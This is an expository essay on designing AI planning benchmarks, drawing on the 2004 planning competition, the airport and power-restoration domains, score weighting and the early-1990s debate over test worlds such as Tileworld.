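The 2004 competition added two features to PDDL that were also hard to translate. One was the derived predicate, a fact that no action changes directly but that follows from other facts by a rule. In a power network, two points are connected if they are directly linked, or if one is directly linked to a third point that is connected to the other. The planner applies the rule until nothing new follows, and treats every connection it hasn't derived as absent. Hoffmann and Edelkamp call this calculation trivial for a planner that knows the complete situation.

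The simplest way to remove a derived predicate is to turn its rule into an action, so the planner has to take a step to derive each conclusion. Any ordinary action that might affect the conclusions erases them, and the planner has to derive them again.

Turning a rule into an optional action fails when a condition requires a derived fact to be false. In PSR, the planner may operate a switch only if no power source is feeding a faulty line. If the rule that detects this becomes an optional action, the planner can meet the condition by never taking that action.

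Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel devised a general method that forces the planner, after every ordinary action that could affect the rules, to apply them until nothing changes. A rule about pairs of objects has 400 possible conclusions when there are 20 objects, so in the worst case a planner may need about 400 steps between one ordinary action and the next. They also proved that, in the worst case, no general method can avoid a very large increase in the size of either the description or the plans. *PDDL Axioms Are Equivalent to Least Fixed Point Logic (Extended Version)* (2025) still cites this result as a reason for keeping derived predicates in the language.

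There is direct evidence that planners do better when they handle the rules themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues report that in some domains, a version of the planner FF with very simple support for derived predicates did much better than the standard FF on the converted problems. The developers of another 2004 entrant chose direct support for the same reason. *Marvin* (2011), which describes that planner, adds that the competition's converted problems could not be very large, because the files grew too big and the problems became too hard to solve.

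The other new feature, the timed initial literal, is a fact that becomes true or false at a fixed time whatever the planner does. Suppose somebody has to work from 9:00 to 19:00, and a bar is open from 19:00 to 23:00. With time starting at midnight, the converter replaces this timetable with three artificial actions. The first lasts nine hours and starts the working day, the second lasts ten hours and both ends the working day and opens the bar, and the third lasts four hours and closes the bar. A fourth action, lasting 23 hours, has to start before anything else and forces the planner to run the other three back to back.

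With this conversion, the description and the plans grow much less than with the one for derived predicates, only in proportion to the number of timed events. But Hoffmann and colleagues report that, as they expected, planners did much worse on the converted versions of both features.

The comparison is rough, partly because different planners attempted different versions. In PSR, six satisficing planners attempted the medium-sized problems with derived predicates, but only two attempted the same problems without them. Still, the result for timed events suggests that the growth in size is not the only difficulty. The artificial actions must follow a strict order that is obvious to a person, but a general-purpose planner has to discover it through search.

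### Power supply restoration in two languages

PSR, in which the planner restores electricity after a fault by opening and closing switches, was the hardest domain to convert. The most natural version uses logical formulas and derived predicates to work out where the power flows. For medium-sized networks, the organisers could remove either the formulas or the derived predicates, but not both. They tried about 20 ways of producing a pure STRIPS version, and each led to unmanageable descriptions or plans. The attempts failed because removing the derived predicates created actions with a great many conditional effects, which were then impractical to remove.

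The medium-sized problems also show that having fewer actions does not always make a problem simpler. In one comparison between versions with the same networks, faults and goals, removing the derived predicates reduced the number of actions and rules from 3,302 to 71. However, one of the remaining actions has thousands of conditional effects, and the plans are considerably longer.

For the small STRIPS version, the organisers had a separate program calculate the power flow in advance. Its output lists which circuit breakers will open if the planner closes a given switch while the others are in given positions. Lines, faults and connections no longer appear in the problem. This goes beyond compilation as Nebel defined it, because the program examines the specific network and its faults and does part of the reasoning. The planner still has to work out which switches to change.

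The resulting problems have an unusual structure. Instance 25 has a goal with 9,216 alternatives, any of which is enough. STRIPS doesn't allow alternatives in a goal, so the converter added a "goal reached" fact and a separate action for each alternative. Those actions make up 98% of the instance's 9,400 actions. Three other instances have smaller peaks in the number of actions for the same reason.

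The advance calculation is also the reason more than two-thirds of the actions in a small instance can add or require the same fact. It lists combinations of switch positions with their effects on the whole network, so every part of the network directly affects every other part.

In the large version, power spreads from one device to the next through rules about neighbouring parts of the network. One instance has 7,498 actions and rules. At most 31 of them (0.4%) can make the same fact true, and at most 542 (about 7%) have the same fact as a condition.

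The small and large versions contain different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language. But network size doesn't convincingly explain the difference, because the organisers can trace the dense connections in the small version to the advance calculation, and they didn't find the pattern in any other version of PSR.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the small version preserves much of the domain's original difficulty, partly on the grounds that planners had trouble with it even though it is small. This is weak evidence, because planners may have trouble with the two versions for different reasons. In the large version, most planners may have struggled because their relaxed plans were inaccurate about the effect of the rules for derived predicates, which the small version doesn't have.

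Compilation is still clearly better than dropping constraints. A plan for the STRIPS version of Airport obeys the same safety rules as a plan for the ADL version, whereas a plan for the STRIPS lift may depend on a passenger staying put when the doors open. But two versions of a problem can describe the same network, faults and goal and still differ greatly in structure, including the length of their plans, the choices at each step and the usefulness of a planner's estimates.

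## Why the three goals conflict

Compilation let more planners read the 2004 problems, but it couldn't supply more applications or settle what a good suite should contain. Hoffmann and colleagues explain only briefly why their goals conflict. They say accessibility conflicts with realism because it calls for simple language, and diversity conflicts with realism because organisers can't find many suitable applications in the time they have. They don't mention a conflict between diversity and accessibility, but one appears in the competition's results. Writing each conflict as a short argument makes it easier to see what would have to change to remove it.

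### Realism and accessibility

1. An accurate description of an application usually needs a rich language.
2. Most systems can read only a simpler one.
3. A benchmark that few systems can read compares few systems.
4. Therefore, a more accurate benchmark tends to compare fewer systems.

In 2004, this sometimes left very few planners to compare. Only two, SGPlan and LPG-TD, entered the version of Satellite that combined durations with time windows, and they took first and second place. Three entered a fuller version that also included numbers. The organisers rewrote that version without timed events so that more planners could read it, but Hoffmann and Edelkamp report that only SGPlan took part.

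Compilation largely avoided this conflict in the Airport domain. But Nebel proved that conditional effects can't be removed from every problem without either greatly enlarging the problem description or lengthening the plans, so part of the conflict is permanent for planners that can't handle conditional effects directly.

Extending planners may not close the gap between what they can handle and what benchmarks require if designers respond by describing applications in more detail. PDDL2.1 already allowed a planner to choose how long an action lasts, and Hoffmann and colleagues thought this a good way to handle continuous quantities, such as the oil in Pipesworld. However, they noted that planners lagged behind the language in this respect.

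In engineering, the obstacle is often software. *Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) discusses tests for optimisation algorithms that can only try a solution and see how good it is. Many real problems of this kind need a simulator to evaluate each solution. According to the paper, benchmarks that use these simulators are scarce because academics don't know the tools and have limited access to commercial software. Better algorithms would not remove this obstacle, but money and cooperation from industry might.

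### Realism and diversity

1. Realistic problems have to come from applications.
2. Designers can obtain only a few applications in the time they have.
3. A few applications are unlikely to cover many kinds of structure.
4. Therefore, a suite made only from applications will be less diverse than one that includes invented problems.

The supply of applications varies widely between fields. The MIPLIB 2017 team could choose from thousands of instances. Kononova and colleagues consider the supply much better in discrete optimisation, where the choices are separate options, than in continuous optimisation, where they are points on a continuous scale. They cite a catalogue of 63 optimisation test problems, suites and generators, of which only 15 correspond to problems inspired by real ones. *Automatic Generation of Multi-Objective Optimization Benchmark Problems* (2026) adds that problems from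 real applications are typically expensive to obtain and often confidential.

A large pool of submitted problems weakens the claim that few applications are available, but it isn't a random sample of real use. People can submit only what they are free to publish and have time to prepare, and a company may keep its most valuable problems secret. A designer can select a varied suite from the pool and still not know how common each kind of problem is in practice.

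Adding more problems to a benchmark collection can also make results harder to compare. Hoffmann and Edelkamp warned that if the collection grew too large, authors might test their planners on quite different parts of it. They thought it more useful to improve performance on the existing domains than to add new ones quickly.

The claim that a few applications can't cover many structures looks weaker. By the organisers' own measures, the 2004 suite was more varied than its predecessors, even though most of it came from just five applications. It still had obvious gaps. Hoffmann and colleagues mention autonomous robots, the search for security holes in computer networks, and online manufacturing as applications whose structure the suite might not cover. The organisers could presumably have filled some of these gaps with more time and more willing companies, so this conflict depends mostly on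 how much of each is available.

### Diversity and accessibility

1. A new kind of problem may need a language feature that the existing problems don't use.
2. Some systems don't support that feature.
3. Those systems will have no results on the new problems.
4. Therefore, a more diverse suite may leave systems with results on different problems, which makes them harder to compare.

In the 2004 competition, for example, SGPlan took 16 first places among satisficing planners, and Fast Diagonally Downward, a variant of Fast Downward, took six. On problems without time or numbers, Fast Diagonally Downward took six first places and SGPlan took three. SGPlan's other 13 were on problems that Fast Diagonally Downward couldn't read. The overall count therefore partly reflects the range of problems SGPlan could read, which is an advantage only to users who need durations.

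Gaps can appear within a single domain too. In the version of Dining Philosophers without derived predicates, the organisers could write instances beyond number 29 only in ADL. Two satisficing planners and two optimal ones had scaled well as the number of philosophers grew, but none of the four supported ADL. No planner solved the larger instances, and the results don't show how far these four could have got.

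A problem with a new structure doesn't always require a new language feature. STRIPS can describe both the box-pushing game Sokoban and a delivery problem, though the two are very different. The gaps would also disappear if every planner supported the whole language. This conflict therefore depends largely on current tools, though it will return whenever designers add a feature that developers haven't yet had time to support.

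### A conflict that more applications would not remove

Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, a survey of good practice, list four desirable properties of a set of test problems:

- **Diverse:** the problems have a wide range of characteristics, so they reveal the strengths and weaknesses of different algorithms.
- **Representative:** they include the difficulties that are typical of real problems of the same kind.
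- **Scalable and tunable:** researchers can change features such as the number of variables.
- **Known solutions:** researchers know the best solution, or at least the best result so far.

Some of these goals conflict. Real problems, for example, often have no known best solution. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues say it is trivial to check whether a suite is tunable or gives the best solutions, but less obvious how to judge whether it is diverse or representative.

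Diversity and representativeness can conflict even when designers have as many applications as they want. Suppose that all real problems belong to three classes, and that two solvers have these success rates:

| | Share of real use | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Class 2 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Class 3 | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Average weighted by use | | 76% | 72% |
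| Average with equal weights | | 43.3% | 76.7% |

A scores 76 (0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 20) and B scores 72 when each class is weighted by its share of use, but B leads by a wide margin when the classes count equally. If class 1 makes up a share *p* of real use and the other two divide the rest, A's average is 20 + 70*p* and B's is 80 − 10*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.75, so A leads only if class 1 makes up more than three-quarters of use.

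Both averages are correct. A company with the usual mix of problems would solve more of them with A. B would suit a company whose problems all belong to class 2, and would interest a researcher looking for a method that works on many kinds of problem. Adding thousands of applications would make the success rates more precise, and might show that class 1 makes up 78% of use instead of 80%, but it wouldn't establish which average to use.

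Designers could publish the three success rates without an average, but a competition with a single prize has to combine them somehow. Counting solved problems still involves a choice of weights, because it weights each class by its number of problems.

Whether the weights matter depends on the systems being compared. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, includes more tasks from some fields than from others. It compared three weighting schemes, which gave equal weight to each task, to each of six groups based on how often the data were recorded, or to each of seven fields. The ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. A reversal like the one above requires systems with different strengths. This fits Zhang and Hardt's finding that rankings are more sensitive to such changes when the better system varies more from task to task.

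A scoring formula can also weight tasks in ways that nobody chose. SWE-fficiency, a test of whether coding agents can make programs faster, scores agents by a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of one over each result. With results of 1, 1 and 0.01, that sum is 1 + 1 + 100, so the worst task accounts for 98% of it. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that an agent's ten worst tasks, out of 498, made up 58.5% to 82.8% of this sum. Penalising very bad results is reasonable, but a reader might easily mistake such a score for a measure of an agent's typical performance.

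Weighting can stop similar tasks from dominating a score. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that tasks, unlike voters, don't automatically deserve equal treatment, and proposes weights that limit the influence of near-copies. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested a related method that gives less weight to benchmarks with many close neighbours. In one test, copied benchmarks shifted models' rankings by an average of 1.04 places with equal weights and 0.22 places with the new weights. But when results on the copies were only 25% complete, the new weights did slightly worse than equal ones.

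These methods help when the copies are an accident of how people collected the problems. They could do harm when similar problems are common because many users have them. In the example above, reducing the weight of class 1 because its problems resemble one another would put B ahead. A designer can't determine from similarity alone which explanation is right, and so also needs evidence about real use.

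Another solution is to let users set the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) mentions a prototype leaderboard for language models where users can change the weight of different groups of questions and recalculate the ranking. This helps only users who know what mix of problems they face, and it gives up the single ranking that makes leaderboards easy to read.

### Can a designer have any two of the three?

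Hoffmann and colleagues remark that diversity and accessibility alone would have been "comparatively easy" to achieve. Artificial problems need no cooperation from companies, and their inventors can write them in whatever language the planners read. The remark covers only one pair of goals, so it does not establish that a designer can have any two but not all three.

The group considered adding a separate class of domains to the competition, called "Diverse Structure", with problems such as Rubik's Cube, Sokoban and purely random instances. The organisers dropped the idea because the competition was already very large and they thought the applications varied enough.

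The proposal also shows that structural diversity and accessibility are harder to combine than they sound. The group expected that artificial domains exploring the extremes of structure would probably be completely beyond the planners of the time. To compare planners, designers would have had to find smaller or less extreme instances that some of them could solve.

Inventing varied problems is becoming easier, but varied problems aren't necessarily realistic. *Automatic Generation of Multi-Objective Optimization Benchmark Problems*, for example, uses language models to produce artificial problems that show the strengths and weaknesses of particular algorithms.

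A benchmark suite can be both realistic and accessible if its designers stay within one field. *A Benchmark Suite for Multi-Objective Optimization in Battery Thermal Management System Design* (2025) presents 12 problems from research on battery cooling, with real trade-offs such as keeping the battery cool without making the system too heavy. Simulating coolant flow normally takes a lot of computation, so the suite uses surrogate models, which quickly approximate the simulator's output. Anyone can therefore test an algorithm on these problems with little computing power, although a good result is only weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform outside battery design.

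The surrogates may also lose some realism. Kononova and colleagues warn that an approximation can smooth over sudden jumps in the real problem, or distort the sharp changes that constraints cause. An algorithm might then do well on the surrogate but badly on the simulator. Building the surrogate also usually takes many runs of the simulator.

Of the three pairs, realism and diversity are the hardest to achieve by giving up the third goal, accessibility. A designer who doesn't care about accessibility can avoid many simplifications by using each company's own software and the richest available language, but this doesn't persuade more companies to share their problems. The 2004 organisers would still have been limited to the applications they could find.

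A suite can meet each goal partially, which the idea of choosing two also overlooks. Airport's STRIPS version was fairly realistic, was readable by every planner, and added an unusual structure to the suite. The organisers had to decide how much of each goal to give up, often separately for each domain.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to split a competition into separate tracks for different kinds of system. This prevents direct comparisons between systems that solve different problems, and it can also protect less fashionable methods. Nearly all the satisficing planners in 2004 relied on relaxed plans, and Hoffmann and Edelkamp saw a danger that the competition would concentrate research on a few successful approaches. They recommended keeping the separate track for optimal planners partly because it maintained a very different type of algorithm.

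But each track needs enough entrants. The organisers divided only the satisficing prizes by language because they thought four prizes were too many for seven optimal planners, so optimal planners that specialised in durations competed for the same prizes as those that couldn't parse them. More tracks also mean more work. Hoffmann and Edelkamp concluded that the competition had grown too large for two people to run, and suggested dividing the tracks among several organisers and setting up a permanent council to support them.

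Organisers can offer the same domain in several versions, from simple to detailed. A planner that can't handle the full problem may still get results on the simpler versions, and its developers can see which constraint causes it difficulty. In the 2002 International Planning Competition, most domains came in at least four versions: plain STRIPS, one with numbers, one with simple durations, and one in which durations could depend on the objects involved.

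Entering the extra versions takes time. *TALplanner in IPC-2002* (2011) explains that the hand-tailored planner's team competed in all six domains for such planners but left out the numeric versions because it didn't have time to write the rules to guide the planner.

Extra versions of a domain can also distort the final result. The 2004 organisers awarded first and second places separately for each version and added them up, so a domain with more versions counted for more. UMTS, the mobile-call domain, had six versions, while Settlers had one. Four of LPG-TD's eight first places came from UMTS, which Hoffmann and colleagues did not consider a useful benchmark for satisficing planners like LPG-TD. The organisers acknowledged that their totals depended on the number of versions. They could have weighted every domain equally, but that would also have been a judgement about what mattered.

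Kononova and colleagues favour separating benchmarks more thoroughly, with artificial suites for understanding algorithms and realistic collections for choosing them. They argue that researchers want a benchmark to show why an algorithm works, while companies want to know which one to use on a single expensive problem, often with time for only a few trials.

Kononova and colleagues' main example of an artificial suite is BBOB, a widely used set of mathematical functions. One is shaped like a round bowl and another like a bowl stretched in some directions. Comparing an algorithm's results on the two shows how much stretching affects it, and an unrealistically large stretch may make the effect clearer. Kononova and colleagues object to averaging results over the whole suite to pick a winner, because its designers chose each function to isolate a difficulty, not to represent how often that difficulty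 occurs.

One proposal for companies is a shared collection of realistic problems that take little computation to run, with a database of results from many algorithms on each problem. Every problem would be listed with features such as the number of variables, the types of constraint and the number of trials allowed. A company would describe its own problem in the same way, and a program would find the closest match and recommend the algorithm that did best on it. This would also avoid the choice between weighting by use and weighting equally, because the company would need results only on problems like its own.

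The proposal depends on whether problems with similar features favour the same algorithms, which Kononova and colleagues call a key open question. The questionnaire by van der Blom and colleagues suggests that companies may also be unable to describe their problems well enough. Some basic features, such as the number of variables, are easy to state but may not determine which algorithm works.

Researchers would also have to run many algorithms on every problem, record the exact version of each program and repeat the tests as the programs changed. Kononova and colleagues regard coordination as the main challenge, because no single group could build and maintain the whole collection. The 2004 organisers had already rejected a much smaller version of this arrangement when they left out the "Diverse Structure" class.

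## What a result on a simplified benchmark can show

In the 2004 competition, the planner Fast Downward found a plan for 15 planes at Munich airport in under 200 seconds. People might draw several conclusions from such a result, ranging from a report of what happened to a general explanation.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The planner solved this instance | The plan, a check that it works, and the limits on time and memory |
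| It beats another planner on this suite | Results for both on the same instances, with enough runs to rule out luck |
| It would beat the other planner at a real airport | Reasons to think that the simplifications don't change which is better |
| It would work at a real airport | Tests with the airport's own rules, traffic and deadlines |
| It does well because of a particular technique | Experiments that change the technique and keep everything else the same |

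The claims generally get harder to support further down the table, but the order isn't strict. A planner might outperform all its rivals at a real airport and still be too slow for controllers to use. An explanation of why a technique works can be well supported even if nobody has tried the technique on anything except toy problems.

Even a claim about a single suite needs care. Howe and Dahlman drew random samples of domains and found that using a different handful of problems can reverse the ranking of two planners.

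A benchmark score may not support a broader claim if the test lacks external validity or construct validity. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test that produced it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. A test can have one without the other. A benchmark built from one airport's records might predict very well which program will do best there, but be a poor measure of general planning ability because a program that works nowhere else could get the top score. Blocksworld may be a good test of whether a planner can handle goals that interfere with each other, without predicting how well the planner would do at an airport.

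### Removing constraints and removing options

Some results on a benchmark hold for the application as a matter of logic. Which ones do depends on what the designer changed.

Suppose a delivery firm's drivers may work no more than eight hours a day, and a benchmark based on the firm leaves this rule out. Every plan that works in reality also works in the benchmark, so if the benchmark problem has no working plan, the firm has none either. If the cheapest plan in the benchmark costs €500, the firm can't make its deliveries for less than €500. But that plan may have a driver working ten hours a day, so the firm may not be able to use it.

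Now suppose the benchmark keeps the rule but leaves out one of the firm's two vans. Every plan that works in the benchmark also works in reality, because the second van can stay parked. If the cheapest plan in the benchmark costs €600, the firm has to pay at most €600. But if no plan works in the benchmark, one that uses both vans may still work in reality.

Let *R* be the set of plans that work in reality and *B* the set that work in the benchmark. If the designer only removes constraints, *R* is a subset of *B*, so the lowest cost in *B* is no higher than in *R*. If the designer only removes options, *B* is a subset of *R*, so the lowest cost in *B* is no lower than in *R*.

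| Result on the benchmark | Designer only removed constraints | Designer only removed options |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | May break a real rule | Works in reality |
| Proof that no plan exists | Holds in reality | May not hold in reality |
| The lowest possible cost | The real minimum is at least this | The real minimum is at most this |

Planners already use this logic when they calculate relaxed plans, which assume that actions never make a fact false. This assumption removes constraints, so h+, the length of the shortest relaxed plan, can't exceed the true distance to the goal, and a problem without a relaxed plan has no real plan.

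The 2004 domains contain changes of both kinds. In PSR, the power-supply domain, the designers removed a constraint by dropping the capacity limits. Giving the planner perfect information also relaxes the problem, because an operator who knows where the fault is can do anything that an uncertain operator can. So if no sequence of switching can restore a set of lines in the benchmark, none can in reality. But a plan from the benchmark may overload a real line, or depend on knowing the position of a switch that the operator cannot observe.

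Pipesworld's goals specify particular batches, so a planner can't deliver other batches of the same product instead. A plan that meets these goals would satisfy a real customer, but when other batches are closer, the planner might find only an expensive plan, or none.

Airport mixes the two. The designers removed options by allowing only one plane in each segment, and removed constraints by letting planes leave the standard routes. A plan may therefore use a route that controllers forbid, and a proof that no plan exists may hold only because the segments are too large. The results can still be useful, because checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. If a plan keeps to the standard routes, the extra freedom did not make it invalid.

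These guarantees about plan quality also require the benchmark and the application to score plans by the same measure. Airport scores a plan by when the last plane arrives, while a real airport aims to reduce total taxiing time. If *n* planes set off together and the last arrives after *M* minutes, the total taxiing time is at least *M*, because the last plane alone takes that long, and at most *n* × *M*. A plan with the earliest possible last arrival can therefore have up to *n* times the lowest possible total. With 15 planes, this guarantee is too weak to be much use.

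### Why dropping a rule can make a problem harder

The table has no row for difficulty because difficulty doesn't carry over in either direction between simplified and real problems. For example, a planner that struggles with a simplified version of an airport problem won't necessarily struggle more with the real one.

When every plane has to follow a standard route, finding the best traffic plan is NP-complete. Trüg and colleagues describe the task as a form of job-shop scheduling with blocking. In job-shop scheduling, each job has to visit certain machines in a set order, and each machine can handle only one job at a time. "Blocking" means that a finished job stays on its machine until the next machine is free. The planes are the jobs and the taxiway segments are the machines. Because the routes are fixed, the only decision left is which plane waits for which.

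Plans for this version are always fairly short. If 15 planes follow fixed routes of at most 100 segments each, and no plane enters the same segment twice, they make at most 1,500 moves in total. A computer can quickly check a plan of that length, so the problem is in NP.

Without standard routes, the problem is PSPACE-hard. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their benchmark gives the planner considerably more freedom than classical scheduling. Planes can make detours, move out of each other's way and come back, and in Helmert's extremely crowded airports they may need exponentially many moves. Dropping the rule about routes removes a real constraint and makes the problem harder in the worst case, assuming, as most researchers believe, that NP and PSPACE are different.

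Tests by Trüg and colleagues also provide practical evidence for this. They allowed planes to move only along standard routes, both because this was more realistic, since rerouting a plane tends to cause confusion, and because the planners performed much better.

Simplifying a problem often makes it easier. An airport with one plane, for example, is trivial. But removing options can either help a planner by leaving fewer possibilities to search or hurt it by removing the easy solutions. The time a planner takes on a benchmark is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the time it would take on the application. Finding that out requires running the planner on something closer to the application.

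### From toy airports to Munich

Trüg and colleagues did this with four planners on three small invented airports, half of Munich airport, and all of Munich airport. Of the planners, IPP had won part of the 1998 competition, FF had won in 2000, LPG had won in 2002, and MIPS had taken second places in 2000 and 2002.

The next table gives the largest number of planes that each planner handled within ten minutes on the STRIPS version without durations. Toy is the largest of the invented airports.

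| Airport | FF | IPP | LPG | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Half of Munich | 10 | 9 | None | 3 |
| Munich | 5 | 5 | None | None |

LPG and MIPS coped with more planes than IPP on Toy, but IPP did far better than both at Munich. Trüg and colleagues call this result very unusual. It is especially surprising because IPP guarantees a plan with the fewest possible time steps, which usually makes a planner slower.

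Anyone choosing a planner for Munich from the 2002 competition results, or from tests on Toy, could easily have picked LPG, which solved nothing at Munich. The study covers only four planners and one application, and the researchers couldn't tell whether LPG and MIPS failed because of the size of the search or trouble with the converted files. The outcome for a user would have been the same either way, but if the files were the cause, the failures would be little evidence of which search method suits airports.

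The planning language also affected FF's results. With seven planes on Toy, FF needed 6.6 seconds on the ADL version but failed to solve the STRIPS version in ten minutes. At Munich, FF could use only the STRIPS version, because it ran out of memory while preparing the ADL one. The researchers investigated why FF had better times in ADL but couldn't explain it, though the internal order of the actions seemed to be involved.

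Results on small instances were also a poor guide to results on slightly larger ones. FF took 0.83 seconds for four planes at Munich and 335 seconds for five.

Only LPG and MIPS could handle the more realistic version, in which actions take time. LPG again solved nothing at Munich. MIPS handled two planes on half the airport in 95 seconds and three in 405 seconds. Trüg and colleagues checked the plans by hand and found that all had the lowest possible total taxiing time, even though neither planner optimised for it. But with so few planes, there was often only one plan without needless waiting. The wrong objective did no harm on these instances, but that isn't evidence that it would be harmless in heavy traffic.

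#### Comparing the planners with a specialised program

The researchers also wanted to compare the planners with Acore, a scheduling program written specifically for airport traffic, but a fair comparison was impossible, for opposite reasons at the two ends of the scale.

At the small airports, arriving planes often headed for parking positions that departing planes still occupied. Acore couldn't handle this situation, which is rare in reality because flight schedules are designed to avoid it. Acore could handle the Munich instances, but the planners solved too few of them for a useful comparison. MIPS solved two with durations, and Acore found the same plans for both.

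The small airports therefore contained a difficulty that is mostly absent from real airports, and a program that could handle 50 or more planes at Frankfurt would have failed on them. If the small airports had been the benchmark, Acore would have looked worse than planners that were far from able to handle Frankfurt.

A comparison of running times also leaves out the work of writing Acore. In *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* (Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1991), Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell proposed including such work by measuring the time from when a developer first hears about a task to when the system performs it by itself. They expected specialised systems to do well on stable tasks, and more general ones to do well where the tasks keep changing. By this measure, a general planner might beat Acore at an airport that often changed its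 layout, even if it took longer to find each plan. Trüg and colleagues didn't measure development time, so their study can't show whether it would.

#### How much closer the 2004 competition came

The competition results arrived a few days before the study went to print. Without durations, Fast Downward, SGPlan and a new version of LPG each handled up to 12 planes on half of Munich airport within 100 seconds. With durations and scheduled landings, LPG and SGPlan handled up to 11 planes on half the airport in the same time, and up to five on the whole airport within half an hour. LPG had solved nothing at Munich in the earlier tests, so this was fast progress. Planners that had to find the best possible plan improved much less. With durations, they solved only one instance on half the airport, with two planes.

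Trüg and colleagues concluded that planners were not yet powerful enough for real airports, but that real use seemed "within close reach". The first claim is well supported, because by their own standard a useful system would have to produce good plans for about 50 planes at an airport like Frankfurt within a few seconds. The second claim extrapolates from tests with at most 15 planes, mostly on half an airport, and with the wrong objective. Planners have improved a great deal since 2004, but those figures alone could not show how much more they needed to improve.

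The researchers also suggested a reason for the gap. The main difficulty in controlling ground traffic is deciding what to do when two planes need the same segment. The PDDL version mixes these decisions with thousands of ordinary moves, and the planners probably spent most of their time on moves that didn't matter. The researchers proposed a version that describes only the conflicts and the ways to resolve them. If planners did well on that version, the earlier poor results would reflect how the designers wrote the problem as much as any weakness in general planning methods.

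Evidence that a system would work in practice has to come from people using it in their work, as in the 2025 trial in which Airbus engineers applied planning software to samples of their own data.

### The debate over small test worlds

Realistic tests are much less helpful for finding out why a technique works. Suppose one planner beats another on 40 domains. The domains differ in size, dead ends, number of goals and much else, so nobody can tell which feature gave the winner its advantage. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained that competitions between algorithms show which is faster but not why. They also reward polished code, and Hooker thought the time researchers spend polishing it would be better spent on more experiments.

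In the early 1990s, planning researchers argued about whether small artificial worlds were good places to test their programs. Howe and Dahlman recall that many had tired of Blocksworld and were looking for alternatives. The best-known of the new worlds was Tileworld. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented it as a way to compare strategies for deciding when a program should reason and when it should act.

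Tileworld is a grid of obstacles, tiles and holes in which one simulated robot scores points by moving tiles to holes. The world changes while the robot works. Martha Pollack explained it as a simplified delivery job, in which the grid stands for hallways, a tile for a parcel or message, and a new hole for a new delivery request.

It was useful for experiments because nearly everything was adjustable. Researchers could set how fast the world changed, how predictable it was, how much the tasks varied in difficulty and value, and whether deadlines were strict. They could also set how much time the robot spent thinking for each action and how promising a new opportunity had to be before the robot reconsidered its current plan.

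Suppose one robot stops to think whenever a new hole appears, while another always finishes its current delivery first. In a world that seldom changes, stopping wastes little time and sometimes leads to a better target. If new holes appear every few moments, the first robot may do nothing but think. By gradually speeding up the world, a researcher can find the speed at which it becomes better not to stop, whereas a test at one fixed speed would show only which robot does better at that speed.

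#### The case for control

Pollack wanted to map the features of an environment to the design choices that suit it. In a talk at the 1990 workshop, Pollack argued that benchmarks could be useful in planning research as long as researchers could adjust them and measured more than one thing.

Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, who later worked with Dahlman on the study of planning benchmarks, went further in a paper for the same workshop. They thought AI researchers had confused evaluating a system with showing off its performance. Somebody who builds a system to do well on a benchmark tends to treat unexpected behaviour as a bug and remove it, although it might have led to a new idea. Cohen and Howe wanted researchers to start from a hypothesis about why a system behaves as it does, and to measure the suspected cause as well as the performance. They also observed that researchers often showed that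 a technique was enough to produce a result, but rarely checked whether another would have done just as well.

Pat Langley, another contributor, accepted that real problems have practical importance but thought they did little to help separate the causes of a difference in performance. Langley expected the field to begin with rough findings, such as that one method handles unreliable actions better than another. Later work could produce numerical laws that predict results in new situations, and eventually theories that explain them. A benchmark score alone does not establish any of these findings, laws or theories.

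#### The case against

Steve Hanks made the main objection in Hanks, Pollack and Cohen (1993), *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures*. Discussing two experiments with Tileworld robots, he pointed out that the planning method was practical only because the world was so simple. The robot had at most four basic actions and received complete and perfect information without spending time or resources to get it. It never had to consider an action's indirect effects, and its goals all had the same form and hardly affected one another.

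Hanks thought that results on a simplified benchmark were progress only if somebody could argue that they "will somehow inform or constrain the design of a more interesting agent." That argument depends on whether researchers can study one feature of the world in isolation and reach conclusions that still hold when the other features return.

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots, was more dismissive. At the 1990 workshop, he repeated a joke that simulations "are doomed to succeed". He complained that they provide far less sensory information than the real world and usually lead researchers to work on the wrong problems.

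David Chapman, whose programs played video games, argued that toy worlds are often too hard because they are too simple. Real environments are full of patterns that make it easier to act sensibly, and simplification tends to remove them. Simulated worlds, for instance, usually contain random events that follow a simple distribution. A delivery driver can learn to avoid rush hour, but not traffic jams that are equally likely at any time. A program that deals well with the simulated jams might be unable to use the pattern in the real ones.

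The airport result supports Chapman on this point. Standard routes help make the problem manageable, though a benchmark designer might mistake them for a complication that can safely be left out. Chapman's remedy was a varied suite of problems, chosen for the features that make them easier to solve as well as those that make them harder.

#### Test worlds between Tileworld and reality

Phoenix, another test world, was an attempt to be more realistic without giving up control. David Hart and Paul Cohen described it for the 1990 workshop. It uses real map data to simulate forest fires in Yellowstone National Park, and the program being tested sends bulldozers to contain them. Fires spread faster uphill, in dry fuel and with the wind. Researchers can set exactly when a fire starts or the wind turns, and repeat the same situation as often as they like. By 1990, the team had run more than two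 thousand firefighting episodes.

Pollack thought Phoenix was complex and too closely tied to firefighting, and that it lacked a clear measure of success. So even researchers who agreed that experiments were valuable disagreed about how much realism to give up for them.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni proposed testing programs in real software, such as operating systems and databases. People already use these environments, and experiments in them take relatively little money, effort and expertise. They can't replace tests of physical action, but they show that an inexpensive test environment doesn't have to be artificial.

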